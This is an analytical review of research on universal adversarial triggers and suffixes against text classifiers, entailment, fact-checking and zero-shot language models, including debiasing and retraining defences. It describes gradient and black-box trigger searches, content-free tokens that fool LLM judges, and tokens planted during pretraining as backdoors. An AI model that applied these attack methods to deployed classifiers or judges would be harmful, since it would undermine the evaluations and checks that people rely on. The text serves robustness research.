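Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, studied this problem in fact checking. They trained RoBERTa on FEVER, a dataset of short claims paired with evidence and labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". These labels correspond closely to entailment, contradiction and neutral. They searched for one-word triggers to put in front of the claims, running a separate search for each of the six combinations of correct and target label.

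The best trigger lowered F1 on supported claims from 0.938 to 0.014. (F1 combines the share of a label's claims that the model finds with how often the model is right when it uses that label.) But of the 18 best triggers, three for each combination, eight were negation words ("nothing" three times, "nobody" and "neither" twice each, and "none" once). Five of these came from the attacks on supported claims. The researchers suspected that negation words work partly because they reverse the claim, making "refuted" the correct answer.

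The paper's text attributes the 0.014 figure to a negation word, but its table shows that the trigger was "only", while "nothing" gave 0.017. This doesn't make the attack any more convincing, because "only" can also change the correct answer. Cyprus is a major tourist destination, for example, but "Only Cyprus is a major tourist destination" is false.

Atanasova and colleagues did not ask people to label claims with a trigger in front, so the reversal remains a hypothesis. "None Cyprus is a major tourist destination" is about as ungrammatical as the example with "nobody".

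To find triggers that keep the meaning, they added a second objective. A second RoBERTa model, trained to score how similar two sentences are on a scale up to 5, compares the claim with and without the trigger. The search then looks for the word that minimises

$$(e' - e)^{\top}\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L} + (o' - o)^{\top}\nabla_{o}\mathcal{L}'.$$

The first term is the usual estimate for the fact checker. In the second, $o$ and $o'$ are the similarity model's embeddings of the current and candidate words, and $\mathcal{L}'$ is low when that model gives the two claims the highest similarity. The researchers weighted the two losses 0.6 to 0.4 because with equal weights the search tended to keep its starting token. A search took 169 minutes instead of 29.

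The table gives the fact checker's F1, averaged over the ten best triggers for each combination.

| Correct label → target label | No trigger | Ordinary search | With similarity objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| supported → refuted | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |
| supported → not enough information | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 |
| refuted → supported | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| refuted → not enough information | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 |
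| not enough information → refuted | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 |
| not enough information → supported | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 |

The second objective reduced the average drop in F1 from 0.264 to 0.103. The ordinary search caused a very large drop only in the first row, where a negative word could make the target label correct. This could be because the triggers reversed the claims or because the model had learned to treat negative words as a sign of "refuted".

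The similarity objective did not remove every negation. "Never" remained and lowered F1 on supported claims to 0.048. The paper's main text reports one negation word among the new top 18, while its appendix reports two, perhaps because the list also contains "didn", the first part of "didn't". The list also includes "always" and "every", which can both turn a modest claim into one that the evidence doesn't support.

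### New claims written around the triggers

Atanasova and colleagues also wanted attacks that read like ordinary sentences. They trained the language model GPT-2 on FEVER, gave it five trigger words and a piece of evidence, and had it write a claim containing at least one of the words. They then used an entailment model trained on SNLI to discard claims that did not seem to have the intended label. This is a weak safeguard, because trigger words can fool entailment models too.

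Two annotators rated the quality of the 312 claims that were kept, half written with triggers from the ordinary search and half with triggers from the similarity search. They also chose a label for each claim, and a third annotator settled disagreements about labels. Quality averaged 4.48 out of 5. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.54 for quality but only 0.38 for the label, so even fluent claims often had no obvious answer. GPT-2 also frequently wrote claims that didn't have the intended label. Its F1 against the annotators' labels was 60.7% with the similarity triggers and 56.6% with the ordinary ones.

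The fact checker's score was 38.4% lower on claims with ordinary triggers than on the original FEVER claims. With similarity triggers, it fell from 0.866 to 0.635, which is a 26.7% drop rather than the reported 23.8%. Some of the model's answers were clearly wrong. For example, it misclassified the claim "Cyprus is a major tourist destination" when given evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination in the Mediterranean.

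It is less clear that the trigger words caused the mistakes. The study does not compare these claims with ones that GPT-2 wrote without triggers, and machine-written claims with disputed labels might be harder to classify even without triggers. The attack is also no longer universal in the original sense, because each piece of evidence gets its own sentence and only the trigger words carry over.

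### Ways to protect the label

Banning words is the simplest remedy. Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words from their sentiment triggers, but a word list can't cover whole phrases. Song and colleagues excluded the same words and still found "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%. The phrase has an unpleasant tone, though few readers would take it as a judgment of the film. In entailment and fact checking, a ban on negations would still allow "only", "always" and "sleeping".

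Similarity scores can be computed for any text, but someone has to choose the minimum acceptable score. In the FEVER study, "only" scored 4.628, and the triggers that the similarity search found for the same attack averaged 4.629. Any cut-off that excluded "only" would therefore also have excluded many of the supposedly safer words.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined how well such scores work in two attacks that replace words with synonyms. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set an average of 4 as the threshold for preserving it. The attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, and 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

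They then raised the similarity thresholds until people agreed on average that the meaning was the same, and added a grammar checker. The success rate of one attack fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on film reviews and from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI. The grammar checker contributed little to the drop. Removing it raised the rate on film reviews only to 11.6%, while removing the limit on how far a replacement word could be from the original raised it to 52.9%.

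These results don't show that most of the original successes had the wrong label. A rewrite can weaken a compliment and still leave the review positive, and strict thresholds probably exclude some harmless changes. Morris and colleagues also note that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English. Unchanged meaning is the wrong standard for triggers, since a sentence about Jeff Dean adds to a passage's meaning without changing who the quarterback was.

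In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used human annotators to check whether attacks had changed the correct label. They applied 14 attack methods to several language tasks, including sentiment and entailment, and kept an example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on a label and it matched the original. About 90% of the automatically generated examples failed, either because the label had changed or because the annotators couldn't agree. The average score of a large version of ELECTRA fell from 93.2 on the ordinary tasks to 41.7 on the examples that passed, although the researchers had deliberately kept examples that fooled several models.

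Attacks written by hand also need to be checked for whether they change the correct answer. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that when people changed words to fool a sentiment classifier, only 58% of their successful examples kept the original sentiment.

Relabelling a sample of inputs with the trigger added would be enough to estimate how often a universal trigger changes the correct answer. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" attack success rate that counts only successes in which people see the same meaning. This rate could be adapted to count only successes in which people still choose the original label. If adding "nobody" fooled a model on every entailment pair but annotators still chose "entailment" for only 40% of them, the real rate would be 40%.

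Researchers now often use language models as judges. In *S1-Evo* (2026), three models judged 96.75% of a sample of attacks to be label-preserving. But *The Wording Effect* (2026) points out that agreement between models doesn't show that they agree with people. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a model judging whether two texts had the same meaning agreed with two annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The wording of the question put to the judge matters too. The judge in *perturber* (2026) tended to treat a persona or an emotional remark in front of a task as a change of meaning, even though such additions need not change the correct answer.

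The last remedy is to add only text that can't affect the label. Naik and colleagues pointed out that Jia and Liang's method doesn't carry over to entailment, because a hypothesis with an unrelated sentence added no longer follows from the premise. So they added phrases that are always true, such as "and true is true". With this phrase, people's labels matched the original ones 91% of the time. Naik and colleagues report no such figure for "and false is not true", the phrase that lowered the models' accuracy the most.

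This method is the safest for entailment, but it excludes nearly all the triggers an unrestricted search would find. A compromise would be to put the trigger words into such statements. If adding "and cats are cats" changed many more of the model's answers than adding "and spoons are spoons", the word "cats" would be responsible, and the correct label would not have changed.

### Triggers that deny nothing

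One defense of the 2019 results is that some of the triggers contain no negation. Adding "championship" or "tv" doesn't reverse the meaning of a hypothesis, yet either word made DA misclassify nearly every entailment pair.

This reply is not quite enough for "championship". Someone who takes "championship There are animals outdoors" to mean that the animals are at a championship should answer "neutral", as DA usually did, because the caption doesn't mention a championship. "Sad" and "scared" are even easier to read as added details. If DA answered "contradiction" for "tv", that would be a clear error, because mentioning a television denies nothing in the caption, but Wallace and colleagues report only DA's accuracy, not which labels it chose.

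Neutral pairs provide a cleaner test, because adding an unsupported detail leaves a neutral pair neutral. In one of Verma and Agarwal's examples, the premise describes a youth kicking a soccer ball and the hypothesis is "cats a funny human kicking". Adding "cats" changed ELECTRA's answer from neutral to contradiction, though no sensible reading of the word justifies the change. The paper's triggers caused this error on neutral pairs far more often than random words did. Some of those triggers may have been negations, but both examples the paper lists for neutral pairs are forms of "cat".

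The correct label also stays the same when "joyously" precedes a contradiction, so DA's "neutral" answers to those pairs are real errors. Wallace and colleagues counted far more errors on entailment pairs, where the correct answer is most open to dispute.

Even the trigger "nobody" provides some evidence that DA relies on a shortcut. With "nobody" added, DA answered "contradiction" for nearly all entailment pairs, whereas a careful reader would probably distinguish hypotheses in which "nobody" can be the subject from those in which it is just an extra word at the front. The basic DA model can't make that distinction because it ignores word order, so even when "contradiction" is a defensible answer, DA hasn't used the grammar that would justify it.

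## Whether the dataset is the cause

Wallace and colleagues concluded that triggers such as "nobody" succeed because models exploit biases in SNLI. Spelled out, the argument has three premises: the trigger works on most inputs, random words don't, and the trigger words occur mostly with the target label in the training data. The conclusion is that the model uses this association and that the dataset taught it. The premises hold to different degrees in the three tasks:

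| Premise | Sentiment | SNLI | SQuAD, on BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger works on most inputs | yes, on 71% and 76% | yes, except on contradictions | no, on 32% to 48% of questions |
| Random words don't work | partly | yes on neutral pairs, partly on entailment pairs | unknown, but the planted answer alone works on 1% to 29% |
| The trigger words go with the target label in the data | unknown | yes, for 23 of 30 words | yes, for about half of the words |

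Only SNLI comes close to satisfying all three conditions. For sentiment, the best of 256 random strings made a classifier misjudge half of the positive reviews, and the link between "fiennes" and bad reviews is a guess.

Even where these assumptions hold, the model might not be using the association. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Competency Problems* by giving models a single word as the premise or hypothesis and leaving the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it and the 50 with the weakest. In ALBERT, a relative of BERT, trained on SNLI, the strongly linked words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They included ordinary words such as "for" and "there", which are too weakly tied to a label to work as triggers.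 The researchers admit that one word beside an empty sentence is nothing like a real pair, but the model's responses did follow the statistics of its training data.

### Other flaws the models could share

The fact that models with different designs fail on the same word is weaker evidence against the dataset than it seems, because the models have more in common than SNLI. ESIM and DA both use GloVe vectors, so an oddity in the vector for "nobody" could affect both. None of the models was trained on many hypotheses that begin with a stray word, and ELECTRA lost 19 points on entailment pairs even when that word was random. An unsupported detail also breaks entailment in any dataset, even a carefully collected one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had attacked only models trained on the same data, and left the search for triggers that work across datasets to others.

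*MINIMAL* found its triggers without using any real reviews, which shows that an attacker needs only the trained model. That doesn't settle whether the model's weakness came from the dataset either.

Lin and colleagues tried to determine whether the models' preferences for certain answer options on RACE came from training on RACE or existed before it. They measured the preferences before and after this training, found no correlation, and concluded that the training had replaced the old biases with new ones. This result supports RACE as the source less strongly than it seems to, because each model scores an option with a final layer that only becomes useful through training on the task. If that layer still had random weights in the first measurement, the preferences measured then would have been partly random too, and unlikely to correlate with the later ones whatever the source of the later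 bias.

A stronger test is to change the training data and see whether the weakness goes away.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a simple version of this test. They took a trained model that failed on some challenge set, trained it further on a small number of examples from that set, and measured it again on both the challenge set and the original test set. They distinguished three outcomes:

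| After the extra training | Their interpretation | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model recovers on the challenge set and keeps its original score | The original data lacked variety | "and true is true" or "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis |
| Neither score changes | The model can't handle this kind of input | misspelled words, very long premises |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has artifacts of its own | arithmetic, Jia and Liang's distractor sentences |

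With the two added phrases, ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training set, to recover more than 90% of the lost accuracy.

ESIM also recovered fully on the arithmetic problems after 100 examples, which can hardly have taught it arithmetic. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the challenge set. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and that 95% of these were neutral. Three simple rules were enough to score above 80%.

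Something similar probably happened with BiDAF. After training on 400 examples with distractor sentences, it had recovered about 60% of the performance it had lost, but its score on the original data had fallen by 7%. The distractor was always the last sentence of the passage, and Jia and Liang had found that models trained on such passages learn to ignore the last sentence.

Inoculation is good evidence that a model can handle an input, but weaker evidence of what was wrong with the original data. The argument about "nobody" requires SNLI to have contained a misleading pattern, while quick recovery shows only that some useful examples were missing. A model that has never seen "and true is true" could fail on it even if no word in its training data favoured any label. Further training could also correct a fault that came from the word vectors.

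### Recovery on known triggers

Verma and Agarwal applied the method to triggers. They trained ELECTRA for one more pass on 6,000 SNLI examples, half of them with a trigger in front of the hypothesis.

| Correct label | Accuracy without a trigger | Accuracy with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | 90.2% → 88.9% | 25.8% → 90.1% |
| neutral | 86.7% → 84.8% | 25.8% → 87.5% |
| contradiction | 91.1% → 91.2% | 83.6% → 92.0% |

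Verma and Agarwal concluded that the model had unlearned spurious correlations. But they tested it on the same triggers they had used in the extra training, so ELECTRA may only have learned to ignore "nobody", "cats" and a few other words at the start of a hypothesis. The Bi-LSTM that Naik and colleagues retrained had this problem, as it handled "and false is not true" but not "green is not red". Verma and Agarwal didn't search for new triggers afterwards, or repeat their test with random words, which would have shown whether ELECTRA had become less sensitive to stray words in general.

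In the test, each trigger appeared only with the label it was meant to attack, so "nobody" always came before a true hypothesis. If the same was true of the extra training data, ELECTRA could also have learned that "nobody" at the front means entailment. Verma and Agarwal describe the triggers in that data as uniformly distributed, which may mean that each one occurred equally often with every label, but they don't say so. After the extra training, ELECTRA did slightly better with a trigger than without one on all three labels. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they would also be expected if ELECTRA had learned to infer the label from the trigger.

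In a better test on RACE, Lin and colleagues retrained three models with a fifth option added to every training question, chosen at random from the 400 irrelevant options that had fooled models most often.

| Model | Original options | With "A, B and C" | With the movie sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 61.4% → 60.1% | 9.4% → 57.6% | 38.1% → 67.0% |
| ALBERT-base | 68.3% → 68.9% | 21.7% → 68.1% | 33.4% → 74.0% |
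| RoBERTa-base | 73.8% → 72.3% | 16.6% → 72.5% | 65.6% → 77.8% |

With the movie sentence, all three models now did better than on the original questions, as the human volunteers had done with irrelevant options.

The retrained models also chose 600 other misleading options less often, even though they had not been trained on them, so they had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. But Lin and colleagues had picked the 600 because they fooled the old models, and many may have been worded like the 400. They also checked a further 1,186 options chosen at random, which is closer to a new search. But an attacker would look for options that fool the retrained model, and a random sample could easily miss those.

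### Attacking again after retraining

Arockiaraj and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on SST, found triggers that made it label negative reviews as positive, added those triggers to the training data, and retrained the classifier. They repeated this cycle 100 times, each time searching for triggers that still worked on the retrained classifier.

| Retraining data | Accuracy without a trigger | Accuracy after a new attack |
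|---|---|---|
| no retraining | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| original reviews, plus copies with triggers on 60% | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| original reviews, plus copies with triggers on all | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| only reviews with triggers | 83.9% | 48.8% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 12% to 48%, but the table starts at 3%. The 12% seems to come from a different attack, the one that favours natural phrases. Either way, a new trigger still fooled the best classifier on about half of the reviews. Recovery was also slow, with accuracy under attack reaching only 11% to 23% in earlier runs of 20 rounds.

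This classifier hadn't simply learned to skip the first three words, because then no new trigger would have worked. But it might have learned to predict "negative" more often, which would raise the figures in both columns, since both appear to cover only negative reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews would show whether it had, but Arockiaraj and colleagues don't report that for the retrained classifiers.

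They infer that the weakness came from the dataset and not from the model, since different training data reduced it. The evidence only partly supports this, because retraining closed just over half of the gap between normal and attacked accuracy. The rest could come from the model, from patterns the new triggers hadn't yet covered, or from the attack itself, since their search could use words of praise, which may have changed the correct answer.

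ELECTRA's 90% and this classifier's 49% are not directly comparable because the tasks and models differ. Someone would have to run the trigger search on the retrained ELECTRA to find out how much of its recovery was real.

### Weakening the pattern in the data

Adding triggers to the training data teaches a model to resist an attack, but it doesn't show whether the original pattern in the data caused the weakness. To test that, one should weaken the pattern and retrain the model. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) came closest to doing this in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*.

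They weighted how much each SNLI example counted during training, choosing the weights to make every common word occur about equally with all three labels. Suppose a word appears in 90 contradictions, five neutral pairs and five entailments. To balance the labels, each neutral or entailment example needs 18 times the weight of each contradiction. Doing this for 3,866 words at once is harder, because most sentences contain several of them. On average, the share of each label among a word's examples was 5.7 percentage points away from one third before the weighting and 4.0 points after it. Many of the most lopsided words improved much more.

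To measure whether a model had learned the pattern, Serrano and colleagues took examples containing a given word and compared the model's accuracy on those with the word's usual label and those with an unusual one. In the SNLI training set, 2,368 examples with "nobody" in either sentence are contradictions and 13 are not. A model that ignores this imbalance should be equally accurate on either kind of example. They then calculated how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be if the model's errors fell at random.

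For RoBERTa trained on the original SNLI, this probability was below 10⁻²². After training on the weighted data, it was about 10⁻¹⁴, which is weaker but still overwhelming evidence of bias. General pretraining doesn't explain the bias, because LSTMs trained on no other text gave 10⁻⁸³ before weighting and 10⁻⁷⁵ after.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that bias is not purely a "data problem". This is reasonable as advice on how to remove bias, but it doesn't rule out SNLI as the cause. The LSTMs had learned even their word vectors from SNLI, so whatever they associated with a label must have come from there. The weighting had also raised the average deviation for pairs of neighbouring words from 5.9 to 12.2 points, and a model could relearn much of the old pattern from these pairs. It also had little variety to learn from, because the weighting only gave more weight to the same few unusual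 examples.

Their results on QNLI, where a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, are better evidence that the model matters too. On the original data, the LSTM showed a very strong bias (10⁻⁶¹), while the three RoBERTa models gave values between 0.006 and 0.05. The LSTM evidently learned a shortcut from this dataset that the RoBERTa models learned only slightly or not at all.

These probabilities don't measure how large a bias is, and unusual examples may be harder for reasons unrelated to bias. For example, you can rarely tell from a photo caption what someone's "favorite" thing is, so the few SNLI pairs that use the word and aren't labeled neutral may have doubtful labels. Serrano and colleagues also didn't try any triggers. Adding "nobody" to the start of hypotheses given to the LSTMs trained with and without the weights would have tested the causal claim much more directly.

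Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, also found that changing the data could not fully remove a model's bias towards contradiction words. They had more success changing the model. They trained a small component whose only input is which words occur, and forced the main model to learn features unrelated to that component's.

### Product-of-experts training

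Product-of-experts training is similar. It usually multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of a hypothesis-only model during training, so the main model gains little from learning to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Researchers remove the hypothesis-only model for testing.

Mathew uses the name for a simpler method, which gives each training example the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{c^{1.5} + \epsilon},$$

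where $c$ is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With this method, ELECTRA's accuracy on SNLI was 89.1%, compared with 89.3% after ordinary training. It gave the same answer as the hypothesis-only model on 45.0% of the test pairs instead of 49.85%.

A perfect model agrees with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter is right, so the goal shouldn't be zero agreement. Mathew gives two conflicting figures for the hypothesis-only model's accuracy. The higher one, 57.7%, can't be correct if all the numbers come from the same test set, because two models that are right on 89.1% and 57.7% of pairs must both be right on at least 46.8%, which is more than the reported agreement. If the lower figure is correct, a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model on 45.8% of pairs, so there was little excess agreement left to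 remove.

A more serious problem is that the weights depend on how confident the hypothesis-only model is, not on whether it's right. A model needs to see entailment pairs with "nobody" in the hypothesis to unlearn the shortcut, but the hypothesis-only model will confidently label such a pair a contradiction, so the pair gets a low weight. The published weights also don't match the formula. For confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, the first weight should be 3.7 times the second, but in Mathew's table it is ten times the second.

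On 150 pairs with a negation and many shared words, accuracy was 82.7% with debiasing and 78.9% without it, a difference of about six pairs. Mathew did not test any triggers, so the study can't show whether "nobody" would still fool the debiased model.

### What counts as spurious

All of these methods rely on researchers knowing which associations a model should not learn. Gardner and colleagues proposed a strict rule that no single word should make any label more likely in a task that requires understanding language. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. The rule applies even to "amazing" in film reviews, because the word can follow "not" or be used sarcastically, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence.

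They also modelled how artifacts arise. Imagine a two-label task in which a word is at first equally common with both labels, but annotators discard a fraction $r$ of the examples that pair it with the label they find less natural. The share of the remaining examples with the other label is then

$$p = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

If annotators discard half, the share rises from 50% to 67%. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't change it.

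To find such words in SNLI, Gardner and colleagues used a significance test instead of PMI. If a word occurs $n$ times and a share $\hat{p}$ of its occurrences have some label, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 1/3}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}/n}}.$$

With 28,000 words to test, their threshold is about 5. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, has a $z$ of only 3.2. A word that occurs 10,000 times and has the same label in 40% of cases has a $z$ of 14, although its PMI is low. By this standard, a very large number of SNLI words are artifacts. But $z$ grows with the number of occurrences, so a high value can be strong evidence of a small bias.

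Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept the reasoning about single words and argue that it can't stop there. Their example is a training set of four reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set satisfies the rule. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and will then misjudge "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but because these reviews are only two words long, it would leave the model nothing to learn from. Serrano and colleagues found a larger bias in neighbouring words, which shows that the difficulty is real.

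Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that balance is desirable. People rely on default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data couldn't learn them. The two researchers would rather have models recognise when the context is insufficient, and then either ask for more or decline to answer.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that the rule treats very different words alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both predict praise. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the link between "pizza" and praise is accidental, and it would disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza. To make "amazing" uninformative, people would have to write "wasn't amazing" about as often as "was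 amazing". Eisenstein concludes that we can't identify the harmful correlations by counting words without some knowledge of the task.

On this view, an actor's name such as "fiennes" is a clear case of a word that shouldn't matter, while "lifeless" is not. "Nobody" is harder to classify because it shouldn't decide the label without the premise, but replacing it in a grammatical sentence often changes the correct label.

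*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes necessary features from sufficient ones. A word is necessary for a label to the extent that replacing it would change the label, and sufficient for a label to the extent that adding it to an example with another label would change the example's label to that one. A director's name is neither, while negations are often necessary but rarely sufficient. A trigger's attack success rate in effect measures how sufficient the word is for the model, and "nobody" was sufficient for DA on more than 99% of entailment pairs.

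The distinction between irrelevant features and necessary words affects what retraining should aim for. Joshi and colleagues report that existing debiasing methods work for irrelevant features, such as two exclamation marks that they had deliberately correlated with the neutral label. For necessary words, balancing the data did not make models equally accurate with and without the word, and erasing the word from a model's internal representation made it significantly worse at the task.

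## Triggers in models never trained on the task's dataset

A general language model can classify film reviews without training on labelled reviews, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts the review in a prompt, asks whether it is positive, and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "yes" or "no". If the model was never trained on SST or SNLI, it can't have learned a shortcut from them, so a trigger that still causes errors must work for some other reason.

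The weakness could have three sources, and each one predicts something different:

| Source | How it could make a trigger work | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| The task's data | A word occurs mostly with one label | The trigger works on models trained on that dataset and fails on others |
| Pretraining | General text contains odd associations between words | The same trigger works on many tasks, on models with similar pretraining |
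| The form of the answer | Some text makes "no" or "option B" likely, whatever the question is | The trigger works on many topics but fails when the model has to answer in another form |

It is hard to be certain that a general model was never trained on the task's dataset. SST and SNLI have been public for years, so copies may be in the model's pretraining data, or its developers may have used them for instruction tuning.

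### Triggers found before anyone chooses a task

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, looked for weaknesses that come from pretraining. They used RoBERTa, which was pretrained to fill in missing words in ordinary text. A prompt-based classifier reuses this ability. The developer adds a phrase such as "It was ___." to a review, and counts "good" in the blank as positive and "bad" as negative. A conventional classifier has no blank and uses a new final layer to turn RoBERTa's representation of the text into a label.

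The researchers searched for triggers on RoBERTa itself. Using Wikipedia sentences with a word missing, they ran the gradient search to find strings that made the correct word improbable. They then trained classifiers for six tasks, including film reviews, news topics, hate speech and fake news, and added the triggers to the inputs. The search therefore used no labels or examples from any of the tasks. For the conventional classifiers, they ran a separate search for strings that changed RoBERTa's summary of a text as much as possible.

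The table gives attack success rates for five-word strings, averaged over the six tasks:

| Added text | Prompt-based classifiers | Conventional classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 17.7% | 7.0% |
| Triggers found on RoBERTa | 49.9% | 9.3% |

These rates overstate how often a single trigger works, because Xu and colleagues tried three strings on each text and counted a success if any of them changed a correct prediction. But they scored random strings the same way, so the 32-point gap between triggers and random strings for prompt-based classifiers is evidence that a pretrained model can pass on a weakness to classifiers built from it.

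They concluded that conventional classifiers are not vulnerable to triggers from the pretrained model. Training on the task drastically changed RoBERTa's summary of a text, so a string tuned to the old summary lost its effect. Conventional classifiers can still be vulnerable to other triggers. Under attack from Verma and Agarwal's triggers, which came from another model trained on SNLI, a fine-tuned ELECTRA got most entailment pairs wrong. Weaknesses that conventional classifiers learn from the task's data therefore seem to matter more than those left over from pretraining.

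Many of the trigger words, such as "replay", "share" and "cancel", look like leftover text from web pages. Xu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's pretraining text contained badly cleaned pages, from which it learned spurious associations. These words would then closely resemble the giveaway words in SNLI, except that they would come from careless web scraping rather than hurried crowd workers. But the same triggers also succeeded about 41% of the time on classifiers built from BERT, which learned from Wikipedia and books and so had seen little text from web buttons. Perhaps any sufficiently odd string would have caused many of the same errors. The study has no figure for random words on BERT, so it's hard to know.

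A second experiment tested whether pretraining can create triggers. The researchers continued RoBERTa's pretraining so that rare tokens such as "cf" always produced the same internal representation at the blank, then trained prompt-based classifiers on the altered model. At least one of six planted tokens changed the prediction for 99.5% of texts on average, which shows that an association from pretraining can survive later training. The planted tokens stayed effective as the classifiers saw more training examples, whereas the natural triggers weakened. Most of the classifiers had only 16 training examples per label, so much of the pretrained model's behaviour remained.

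Classifiers were more robust when the blank was part of a phrase like "It was ___." than when it stood alone next to the text.

### Suffixes that lower zero-shot accuracy

The classifiers in that study still had a little training on each task. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, tested models with none. They used three small language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B, on five tasks:

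- SST
- RTE, an entailment task with two labels
- MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing
- BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage
- PIQA, which asks which of two ways to do an everyday physical task would work

The search used only Qwen2, with examples from all five tasks at once, to find a suffix that made the correct answers less probable. For each position in the suffix, the method keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary, adjusts these probabilities by gradient, and finally picks the most probable token. The search excluded the answer words, so the suffix couldn't simply contain "no". The suffix went between the question and the words "The answer is:".

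The table gives zero-shot accuracy without a suffix and, in brackets, the change in percentage points with a four-token suffix.

| Task | Qwen2 | Phi | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91% (−17.2) | 71% (−28.9) | 45% (−2.3) |
| RTE | 83% (−5.5) | 57% (−14.1) | 57% (−9.4) |
| MRPC | 77% (−28.1) | 73% (−45.3) | 73% (−40.6) |
| BoolQ | 74% (−16.4) | 69% (−0.8) | 49% (−14.1) |
| PIQA | 64% (−6.3) | 48% (−0.8) | 55% (−3.1) |

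The largest drop, for Phi on MRPC, is probably the least interesting. Phi was right on 73% of pairs without the suffix and about 27% with it, which add up to 100%. Suffixes of six and ten tokens changed its accuracy by exactly the same amount. This would happen if Phi answered "yes" to every pair before the attack and "no" to every pair after it. The RTE results follow the same pattern, falling from 57% to 43% at all three lengths.

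If that happened, Phi wasn't comparing the sentences, so the suffix can't have exploited a shortcut for comparing them and only made one answer word more probable than another. Counting how often Phi gave each answer would show whether this happened, but Soor and colleagues report only accuracy and the probability the models gave the correct answer.

Qwen2 is a better test because it could do most of the tasks. It lost 17 points on SST, so a string found without targeting any one label damaged a classifier that had been working well. But the study has no random suffixes for comparison, and any four stray tokens just before the answer might do some harm. The smallest changes also mean little. The published figures are consistent with a test on 128 examples per task, where a change of 0.8 points would be a single example.

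Soor and colleagues also repeated the test with four solved examples in the prompt, and concluded that the examples partly protect models. The average loss fell from 18 points to 7 on Phi and fell slightly on TinyLlama, but it grew from 15 points to 25 on Qwen2. The Qwen2 losses for SST and BoolQ are identical at all three suffix lengths, which may be a copying error, but the loss also grew on the other three tasks.

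Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that language models asked to check an answer against a reference solution often accepted replies with no content, such as a lone colon or the word "Solution". GPT-4o wrongly accepted 14.6% of them on average. Leaving the question out of the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate of wrong acceptances on grade-school maths problems from 87.6% to zero, so the form of the request was at least partly responsible for the errors.

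### One suffix for many topics

The best evidence about the form of the answer comes from Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe built to make decisions. A developer writes a question with a fixed set of possible answers and puts the document in a separate field. Jev returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. Because the question defines the task, the same model can sort news in one application and patents in another.

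In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev on nine sets of documents, including news stories, encyclopedia entries, patents, court decisions and scientific papers. Each set had its own yes/no question, such as "Is this news text about sports?" They tried to change Jev's answer from "yes" to "no", using only documents for which "yes" was correct and Jev gave it a probability of at least 0.8.

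The search used only black-box access to the model. It made small random changes to a short suffix and kept the versions that most raised the probability of "no", averaged over ten documents. The finished suffix was then added to documents that the search had not used.

The researchers also banned words related to the subject of the question. A sports story remains a sports story if the added text doesn't mention sport, so these suffixes, unlike "nobody", don't change the correct label. They left film reviews out of their totals because almost any added text could affect a review's sentiment.

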